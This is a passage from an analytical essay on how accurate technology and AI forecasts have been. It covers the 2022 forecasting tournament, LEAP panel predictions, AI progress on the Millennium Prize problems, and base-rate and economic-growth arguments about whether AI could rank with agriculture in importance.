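In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got only 1 of his 17 harder predictions right. Karnofsky concludes that the three writers were mediocre as a group but far from clueless, and that people who study AI carefully today should do better than novelists making casual remarks.

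He agrees that futurists have often been far too confident, but he doesn't think this shows that they knew nothing. Someone who is right about 45% of difficult predictions and claims to be right about 95% looks foolish, yet the predictions may still be worth hearing. The LEAP panel partly avoids the problem of overconfidence by stating its uncertainty.

Others score futurists much more severely. Spicer notes in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report* that this kind of scoring is controversial, and cites the programmer Dan Luu's analysis of a list of well-known futurists. None of those Luu could score got more than about 10% of their predictions right.

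Part of the gap comes from how Karnofsky and Luu treat near misses. Karnofsky leaves them out of his percentages, while Luu considers them misses. Counting all of Arb's ambiguous cases and near misses as wrong would lower Asimov's score from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40%, and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%. All three scores would still be far above 10%.

Luu is also stricter about what counts as a prediction. Luu doesn't score claims that something "may well" happen, because they can't turn out to be false. Arb sometimes counted such claims as correct. The biggest difference is probably whom they scored. Luu's futurists became known for bold predictions, and several expected rapid progress to continue in almost every field. Ray Kurzweil is the clearest example. Even by Karnofsky's account, 52% of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019 were flatly false.

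Scorers can also be too harsh. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later. Arb still marked the prediction as wrong, and a reader of Karnofsky's essay complained. When Spicer had an AI model re-score some of Asimov's predictions using much the same rules, its scores matched Arb's in only seven of ten cases. When scorers disagree this much over individual predictions, small differences between forecasters' scores mean very little.

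Luu's approach is better for deciding whether to bet on a prediction exactly as written, while Karnofsky's is better for deciding whether thoughtful people have any idea where things are heading. Karnofsky's modest conclusion on the latter question seems right.

### Predicting how much a technology will matter

A technology forecast can be about whether something will be possible, when it will arrive, or how much it will matter. The LEAP question about 2040 is about how much AI will matter, and there is less evidence on this kind of forecast than on the others.

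The limited evidence isn't encouraging. *Futurism's Track Record*, an online post based on wide reading of old predictions, describes past futurists as fairly good at judging what would be technically feasible, often too optimistic about timing, and poor at foreseeing long-term social consequences. These are one reader's impressions, but more systematic evidence supports them. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on course to, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Experts in the relevant field did no better than anyone else.

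Arb's scores for the science fiction writers show the same pattern. Arb separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky considers the first group the most relevant to his argument. The second group is more relevant to the LEAP question, and subtracting one set of Karnofsky's figures from the other gives that group's scores.

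| Writer | Right about technology alone | Right about its interaction with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three did worse on predictions about society. Some of the samples are small, and the predictions about society may have been bolder. But Wise found the same pattern in many other people's predictions, most made decades earlier, so it is probably not due to chance. Someone who has been right about AI's capabilities may therefore be much less reliable about its effects on society.

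A prediction about society can be correct without forecasting how important a technology will be. Asimov could foresee people reading on their phones without knowing whether the phone would matter as much as the car. The nearest thing to a scored test of importance uses the lists of "breakthrough technologies" published by *Technology Review*, a magazine owned by MIT. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) checked how large the markets for these technologies had become. Only four had annual sales above $10 billion. Funk also found eight technologies with sales above $10 billion that the magazine hadn't picked, including three above $100 billion.

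The editors missed two-thirds of the big successes on Funk's list, and most of their choices stayed small. Funk suggests that they paid too much attention to new science, when many of the largest markets did not grow out of it. Sales are an imperfect measure of importance, since a cheap vaccine can matter more than an expensive gadget. Some of the magazine's choices may also still succeed. Unlike the LEAP panel, the editors had to spot technologies that few people used yet.

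### What famous cases can and can't tell us

Ithiel de Sola Pool, an American scholar of communications, wrote in 1983 that networked computers would be the printing presses of the twenty-first century. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002), which builds on his work, calls him a visionary. Yet Silver puts the printing press at Level 9 and the internet at Level 8, so on Silver's scale Pool overestimated the internet tenfold. Pool's forecast was still one of the best technology forecasts of the century, which suggests that a one-level error may mean little.

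In 1964 Clarke predicted that communications satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, and do business from Bali as easily as from London. Both became possible, but undersea cables and mobile phone networks contributed much more to this than satellites did.

Computers are the classic example of a technology whose importance forecasters missed. In 1968 the electronics company RCA predicted that the United States might have as many as 220,000 computers by 2000. By 1989 it already had about 45 million, roughly 200 times as many. RCA was thinking of large, expensive machines that needed skilled operators, and it didn't foresee how cheap and easy to use computers would become. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives wireless telephony as another example, whose success surprised even some of its promoters.

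Nuclear power is the opposite case. Kahn and Wiener expected countries to build large numbers of fast-breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, in the 1980s and 1990s. They were right that such reactors were possible, but uranium stayed cheap, breeders were expensive and difficult to run, and only a few countries ever built large ones. Understanding the physics well did not help predict this. Silver does rate another product of nuclear physics, the bomb, as a Level 9 technology.

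Collecting more cases like these wouldn't show how often people misjudge a technology's importance, because people remember forecasts for how they turned out. Suppose that over a century enthusiasts call 200 inventions world-changing, and 10 of them are. If people later remember all 10 successes but only the 5 silliest failures, the enthusiasts will seem to have been right 67% of the time (10 of 15) rather than 5% (10 of 200).

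Lists of skeptics' famous blunders, by contrast, make skeptics look less accurate than they were. They include the executive who saw no future for the home computer but leave out the thousands of people who correctly dismissed inventions that are now forgotten.

Calculating an error rate requires a complete list of forecasts made in advance and a check of each one. Funk could do this because *Technology Review* publishes its choices. Nobody can do it for technologies as important as agriculture, because there have been far too few such technologies.

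## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Most old technology forecasts came without probabilities, so nobody can measure how well calibrated they were. Some recent AI forecasts are easier to assess because the forecasters gave probabilities for events, with fixed rules for deciding whether each event had happened. The earliest large set of these forecasts dates from 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

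### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and specialists, made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes the results.

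The participants badly underestimated AI progress. They forecast AI's scores on MATH (competition problems for high-school students), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). They also forecast when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability they assigned to each actual outcome.

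| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 32 times as much and the median expert 60 times. The participants expected too little from software and too much from industrial plants, and AI's effect on society by 2040 will depend on both.

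Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual participants did worse than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened, but assuming no change would have forecast AI's test scores very badly.

Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy a lot, which is a good reason to give LEAP's group figures more weight than any single expert's. But a median can't remove an error that most of the group shares, and most of these participants made the error about AI.

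The Institute also found that forecasters' short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with their views on the risk of human extinction and other long-run dangers. This makes the plan to judge LEAP's 2040 forecasts by which panelists do well on earlier questions less promising. The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030 and may be more informative. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

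### The Millennium Prize forecast

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In August and September 2025, LEAP's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

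AI solved two of the problems within fifteen months. The first was the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have smooth solutions. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI system proved that smooth solutions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a proof that a computer could check. The system had worked on all six unsolved problems at once. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

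The second was the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and two organizations that specialize in computer-checked mathematics endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

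None of this has resolved the LEAP question, because it depends on the Clay Institute's verdict. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains the rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The solution must be published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally agree that it is right. Five specialists would also have to agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have made it without AI.

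The Clay Mathematics Institute has been cautious about declaring its prize problems solved. In September, its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled." In late November, the institute's own list still had the Riemann hypothesis under "Unsolved," according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). On December 4, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance, but predicted an arduous journey before people understand it.

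Because of the two-year rule, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no." The 2030 question could go either way. If a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof in 2027, the waiting period will end in 2029, leaving the Clay Institute at least a year to decide. But the whole process took more than seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem for which the institute has awarded a prize.

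The official scores could therefore favor experts who misjudged AI. An expert who gave 0% for 2027 because they thought AI would never manage such mathematics will score better than one who gave 30% because they thought it soon would. Mayland gave 2% for 2027, because of the rule, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median expert's 10% for 2027 suggests that many panelists hadn't thought much about the rule, since AI would have had to produce a published solution by the end of 2025. The 2040 forecast best shows what they believed about AI, because the waiting period matters much less over fifteen years. The median expert gave a 40% chance that AI would still not have done it by then.

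The panelists' reasons help explain the mistake. Many who gave low probabilities noted that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That rate was a sensible basis for forecasting human mathematicians, but a poor guide to what thousands of AI agents could do. Others thought the problems needed a kind of creativity that current AI lacked. One expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

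Forecasters outside LEAP did no better on timing. Seventeen people on the forecasting site Metaculus predicted when an AI working independently would solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Their median answer was December 2035 (Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024)).

### LEAP's other measurable forecasts

The table lists LEAP forecasts for which there is already some evidence, along with a few that are still too early to score.

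| Question | Median expert | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Longest software tasks AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8, 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 40.7% by the end of 2025 |
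| AI's share of US electricity | 4% in 2027, 7% in 2030 | Not yet due; about 1% at the time of the survey |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | 18% by 2030 | Not yet due; about 4% in late 2024 |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips | 7.3% in 2027, 20% in 2030 | Not yet due; 0.27% in late 2024 |

The METR forecast was almost certainly too low. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest tasks AI could complete took a human an hour and a half, so reaching 3.4 hours by the end of the year meant doubling about every seven months. METR's results had recently been doubling every four to seven months, so the experts were expecting the slow end of the trend. Anthropic's Mythos model then came most of the way to 3.4 hours before the survey closed. Doubling every seven months from there would give nearly seven hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in early 2027, but the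 median expert expected eight hours in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

AI matched the median expert's 2030 forecast for LiveCodeBench almost five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute says this suggests that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. A reader replied that the score came from only 15 problems. The new model had solved five of them, while earlier models had solved one each. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, so a lucky run could exaggerate the jump, though luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

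Early results on FrontierMath also suggest that forecasters underestimated AI progress. Murphy and colleagues showed the panelists a best score of 19%, and the forecast for 2030 was 75%. By the end of 2025, the best score had more than doubled, closing almost 40% of that gap in roughly a tenth of the time. After the proofs of autumn 2026, the 2030 forecast looks far too low.

AI may also have caught up with superforecasters at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI's forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' accuracy on this test by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. By July 2026, the Institute was reporting that AI had matched it.

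It is less clear how much this result means. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) notes that some panelists expected an early AI win for uninteresting reasons. Many of the questions concern weather, sports or financial data, and with new systems entering every two weeks, one may eventually win by luck. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) also disputes the result on questions taken from prediction markets. Systems are given the current market price for these questions, and none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or machine, clearly did better than that price. Good Judgment has a stake in the argument because it employs superforecasters, but its objections are reasonable.

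Forecasts of AI use are harder to check than forecasts of test scores, sometimes because nobody knows the starting point. The panel was told that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours, but a later version of the same research put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%. To reach the experts' forecast of 18%, the share would have to grow about 2.7-fold from the top of that range or about 11-fold from the bottom.

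The median expert's forecast for driverless taxis requires their share of trips to triple every year from 2024 to 2027. Mayland assumed the share would double each year and arrived at 2.2% of trips. He compares AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because its capabilities grow fast while companies expand city by city and deal with one regulation after another. The 2027 results will be one of the first good tests of whether the experts who underestimated AI's abilities have also underestimated its use.

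### Company leaders and forecasts of lost jobs

Leaders of technology companies have often made the opposite mistake. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. At the end of 2024, more than three years after his deadline, driverless cars provided about one in 370 American ride-hailing trips, all of them Waymo's. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service, a small one, in 2025.

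Predictions about software have been more accurate. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Fourteen months later, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's own code. Amodei's prediction was too early even for his own company, and much too early for the many firms that are slower to adopt AI, but his error was far smaller than Zimmer's.

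Demis Hassabis made a still more accurate forecast in January 2025, when he said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year or 18 months. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved it 20 months after he spoke, so he was nearly right about the date but wrong about the company. Ignoring him just because he had a commercial interest would have been a mistake. LEAP panelists who took him seriously gave higher probabilities than those who dismissed his statement as corporate talk.

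These are only well-known examples, so they can't show how often company leaders are wrong. They do suggest that the type of prediction matters. Hassabis's prediction required only a proof, while Zimmer's and Musk's required working cars, regulators' approval and willing passengers.

Forecasts of job losses have failed in a similar way. Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists is the best-known case. Another is a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, which put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Ten years later, the United States had about 20 million more jobs. Frey and Osborne had estimated which jobs machines might become able to do, and had declined to predict how many would disappear. Many people who cited the 47% figure treated it as a forecast of unemployment anyway.

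### What AI researchers have expected since 2016

Surveys of AI researchers predate LEAP. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked some researchers who had published at two major machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation. They repeated both questions in 2022 and 2023. The table shows the years by which the researchers collectively saw a 50% chance of each.

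| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI to do every task hardly moved for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in one year, after the release of ChatGPT. The date for AI to do every occupation first moved 26 years later, then 48 years earlier.

The gap between the columns is more surprising than the changes within them. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Both questions are about what machines could do, not what employers would choose to use. Yet asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the 2023 forecast by 69 years. A forecast that depends so heavily on wording can't be very precise.

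The researchers also underestimated AI's progress on narrower tasks. In 2016 they expected AI to take about 43 years to routinely find and prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, but it took about ten. They expected AI to write a good high-school essay around 2026, and ChatGPT could do that by the end of 2022.

Repeated revisions in one direction would be a warning sign, because someone who expects to move a date five years earlier at the next survey should move it now. A good forecaster's revisions are therefore unpredictable, and about as likely to move the date later as earlier. One big revision in 2023 doesn't establish a pattern, since ChatGPT was real news, and the forecasts from LEAP's experts don't clearly continue the shift. In spring 2026 their median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2050, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work. But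 LEAP asked different people a different question, so this doesn't show that experts have become more cautious either.

### When surprises show poor calibration

If an event that a forecaster gave a 20% chance happens, that alone doesn't show the forecaster is badly calibrated, since one in five such events should happen. But if four unrelated events given a 20% chance all happen, the forecaster has either been very unlucky (the chance of this is 1 in 625) or has been giving probabilities that are too low.

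Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four AI results in the 2022 tournament gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur. The experts' probabilities give about 1 in 500. This calculation treats the results as unrelated, but the same advances in language models raised scores on all the tests, so a forecaster who misjudged those advances would be wrong about all four results.

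The probability of all four results happening could not be higher than that of the least likely one, however closely they were linked. Superforecasters and experts both rated the Olympiad gold least likely, at 2.3% and 8.6% respectively. So in 2022 the superforecasters probably underestimated how fast AI would progress. The case against the experts is weaker, because an event with an 8.6% probability isn't all that rare.

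The later surprises strengthen the case because the panelists could have learned from the earlier ones. The Olympiad gold was well known by late 2025, yet the median expert still forecast too low a score on LiveCodeBench. In April 2026, with that result also well known, the median expert still chose the slow end of METR's trend. A good median forecast should be too low about half the time, so being too low in 2022, 2025 and 2026 would happen by luck only one time in eight. Some of these misses were also large.

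However, the first forecasts to fail will tend to be the pessimistic ones, even if the panel is well calibrated overall. A forecast of the best score by 2030 can prove too low at any time, but it can't prove too high until 2030 is over. This is a good reason not to read much into the FrontierMath or Millennium problem forecasts yet. It matters less for the METR forecast, which falls due at the end of December. In the 2022 tournament, it affects the Olympiad question, which asked for a year and could be scored in 2025 only because AI had reached the gold-medal standard. Without that question, the result superforecasters considered least likely was the MMLU score, at 7.2%, and for experts it was the MATH score, at 21.4%, which weakens the case against both groups.

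The superforecasters seem to have learned from their mistakes. In 2022 they were more pessimistic about AI than the experts, but by spring 2026 they expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did, and their median date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. They also raised their forecasts on Silver's scale by about twice as much as the experts did. If they have already corrected their old bias, it would be wrong to adjust their 2040 forecast for it again.

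### Capability and impact

People may underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how much difference it will make. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes roughly this point when he says that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the pessimists predict.

The best test of this idea comes from a survey in which the same people forecast both. At the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly early in AI careers, predicted how AI would progress that year. They were much more optimistic about AI than the LEAP panel, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

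| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
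| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were very close on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. So underestimating AI's abilities is not inevitable. People who expected rapid progress predicted it fairly well, though they were forecasting only one year ahead, which is easier than forecasting three years ahead, as in the 2022 tournament. Those in the group who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

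The forecasters, who were among the world's most enthusiastic people about AI, expected more than three times as much public concern about it as there was, but only about half the revenue. Their outdated starting figure explains some of the revenue gap. But tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19 billion, and actual revenue was more than 50% higher, so they also underestimated how quickly customers would pay for AI.

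Forecasts of impact have therefore erred in both directions. A likely explanation is that revenue can grow as fast as people sign up for a service on computers they already own, while driverless taxis need vehicles and permits in every new city. Climate technology also fits this pattern. Radiology fits it less neatly, because the software was easy to deliver but hospitals still wanted radiologists. This explanation is only a plausible guess, since it rests on a handful of cases chosen partly because they are famous.

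The forecasting record affects how to interpret the experts' 35% for Level 9 or above. Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that AI will be able to do most scientific research by the early 2030s. The expert puts the chance of Level 9 or above at 65% if that happens and 22% if it doesn't, or about 35% overall. After the surprises of 2026, the expert raises the 30% to 50%, which raises the total to about 44%. But if the expert then decides that factories, hospitals and governments will take longer to use the discoveries, and lowers the 65% to 45%, the total falls to about 34%. AI's record on tests and theorems supports raising the 30%, but whether to lower the 65% depends on how quickly societies can put a new technology to use.

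## How rare technologies of this rank are, and what that implies for AI

Judged by base rates, the experts' 35% looks very high, because technologies as important as agriculture have been extremely rare.

### From 1% to 38%

If a Level 9 arrives once in a thousand years, as Silver's label implies, the chance of one in any 15-year period is 15/1,000, or 1.5%. Silver's count of at most ten Level 9s gives a similar rate, since nearly all his examples date from the roughly 12,000 years since farming began.

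That treats AI as an invention nobody knows anything about, but it already has enough impact for Level 7. On Silver's scale, each level is about a tenth as common as the one below. So of every 1,000 technologies that reach at least Level 7, about 100 should reach at least Level 8 and about 10 at least Level 9. If all we knew about a technology was that it had reached Level 7, its chance of reaching Level 9 would be about 1%.

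The experts were far more confident than this. In Murphy and colleagues' published Wave 1 results, the experts gave AI an 84% chance of reaching at least Level 7 and a 32% chance of reaching at least Level 9. These figures imply a 38% chance (32/84) that AI will reach Level 9 if it reaches Level 7.

The evidence needed to get from 1% to 38% is easiest to calculate with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

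starting odds = 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.0101

experts' odds = 0.381 / 0.619 ≈ 0.615

factor needed = 0.615 / 0.0101 ≈ 61

By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, the evidence about AI has to be about 61 times as likely if AI is heading for Level 9 as if it will stop at Level 7 or 8. If every technology heading for Level 9 looks as impressive at this stage as AI does now, then only about one in 61 of those that stop at Level 7 or 8 can have looked as impressive. The spring 2026 answers require a factor of between 53 and 71, if the experts put no more probability below Level 7 than they did in 2025.

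For anyone already convinced that AI will at least match the internet (Level 8), Silver's rule gives a 10% chance that it will go further. The experts' forecasts imply a 51% chance (32 divided by 63), which requires multiplying the odds by only about 9.

The 1% also rests on a guess that each level is ten times as rare as the last. Seismologists have counted earthquakes of each size, but nobody has done the same for technologies. The comparison with earthquakes is also imperfect because an earthquake's size is settled within minutes, whereas AI is still improving. A technology that has reached Level 7 and is still changing quickly should have a better chance of reaching Level 9 than credit cards, which have probably already had most of their effect on society.

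### Major technologies have come faster

Economists' lists of important technologies allow a rough check on how rare they are. Economists call a technology such as steam or electricity a general-purpose technology if it is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and makes many further inventions possible. *Economic Transformations* (2005), by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, lists 24 of them, starting with the domestication of plants and animals.

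Fewer than ten of the 24 technologies come from the ten thousand years before 1400, or about one per thousand years. Six appeared between about 1750 and 1900, including the steam engine, the railway and electricity. Seven more, or about one every 14 years, appeared in the twentieth century, including the airplane, the computer and the internet.

Some of this acceleration may be an illusion. The twentieth-century entries include lean production, a way of running factories with little waste, which people in the year 4000 seem unlikely to rank with writing or bronze. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, acknowledge that some scholars accept only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution began: steam, electricity and, more doubtfully, information technology. Even three in 250 years would be more than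 ten times the rate before 1400, and an equally strict standard would also remove some of the ancient entries.

Level 9s also seem to have become more frequent. The printing press, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons all came in the last 600 years. That rate of one every 200 years would give a 7.5% chance of another in a 15-year period, five times the original estimate.

The list also suggests a different starting point for AI. Between four and six of its 24 entries correspond to Level 9 examples, depending on whether the steam engine and the factory system count as the Industrial Revolution. So about 20% of the general-purpose technologies on the list have reached Level 9, and getting from 20% to the experts' 38% requires multiplying the odds by only about 2.5.

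That is too generous to AI, because Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar chose their entries knowing how most of them had turned out. Agriculture and the wheel have also had thousands of years to become so consequential. About ten entries on the list date from after 1850, and none of them are among Silver's examples of Level 9.

### Hanson's growth modes

A faster flow of inventions should speed up economic growth, and the world economy does grow far faster than it did in ancient times. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, models the last two million years as a few long periods of steady growth, separated by transitions to much faster growth. In Hanson's preferred version, world output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years once the transition to industry is complete.

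Two of the LEAP question's examples of Level 9, agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, are Hanson's two transitions. He argues that another may be coming, and it would be a third Level 9 of the same kind. He estimated its timing by assuming that each growth mode lasts for about the same number of doublings of world output, and its speed by assuming that each new mode is faster than the last by about the same factor. On these assumptions, the world economy would come to double about every two weeks, probably within a century.

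Hanson's model is weakest on timing. In his preferred version, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Industry should also have become the larger part of the economy in 2020, with growth speeding up towards a doubling every six years. World output was growing at about 3.5% a year around then, which doubles it in 20 years. In a second version, the dates based on the three most recent modes are 1963, 2032 and 2066. Only 2032 falls between now and 2040. Because there are so few past transitions, the model is little use for predicting any particular 15 years.

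### Roodman's accelerating growth

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) treats the same history as one continuous acceleration. Roodman explains that acceleration by arguing that a bigger economy can fund more research, and one person's discovery can make everybody more productive.

An economy might, for example, start with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produce one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by nine (3 × 3), from 4 to 36, compared with fourfold growth in the first generation.

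David Roodman fitted a model of this kind, with random shocks for events such as plagues and wars, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The model fits very well. It also implies that output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 2031 to 2063.

He is right not to take the infinity literally. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. When that day came last month, it was a little over eight billion. Population growth had peaked in 1968 and fallen by half by 2020.

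Roodman takes his result as a sign that the economy is unstable and could either surge or collapse, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of a surge. But his tests show that growth was faster in the nineteenth century than the model would have predicted from earlier data, and has been slower than predicted since 1990. The smooth version of his curve rises from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037, which would take average growth of 11% a year, about three times the recent rate.

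Models in which AI causes explosive growth by replacing workers have a similar weakness. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that these models depend on adding machines without diminishing returns. If returns fall even slightly, the growth rate eventually stabilizes.

### Garfinkel's doubts about the data

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so all these models rely on guesses about ancient populations. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traces some of these guesses to their sources. As far as Garfinkel could tell, one influential set of estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

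He found very little evidence that growth had been accelerating steadily since agriculture began. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that could have been a one-time jump. If so, there is no long trend for AI to continue, and less reason to expect growth to speed up sharply again.

A reply to Garfinkel's essay accepts most of his complaints about the data but not his conclusion. A 50% error in the population estimate for AD 1 could be enough to undo the apparent finding that population grew faster between AD 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before. But data this poor can't show that growth came in separate jumps either. The reliable figures begin around 1500, and since then growth has sped up over several centuries, which looks more like continuous acceleration than one sudden jump.

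Who is right doesn't matter much for the LEAP question. Holden Karnofsky notes in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* that if growth did change by sudden jumps, another jump might be possible. Either way, growth has been much faster over the past 250 years than in the ten thousand years before. This supports using the recent rate of one Level 9 technology every 200 years instead of one every thousand, but it doesn't support using Roodman's 2047 or Hanson's 2032 as a date for the next one.

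### MacAskill and Ord on living at a special time

The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that people should be very suspicious of evidence that they live at an extraordinary moment. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he considers whether now is the time when a given amount of money or effort, spent directly, can do the most good for the long-run future. Civilization might last a million more centuries, and only one can be the most influential, so before looking at any evidence he gives this century a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

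A claim can be believable despite a tiny starting probability. Any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards is extremely unlikely, yet people rightly believe the order they see when they deal the cards. But if the cards come out in perfect order, probably nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks that seeming to live at the most influential time in history is like dealing the cards in perfect order. People find their own time more vivid than any other, and those who want action on a danger have a reason to exaggerate it, so a mistake in their reasoning is more likely than their actually living at such a time.

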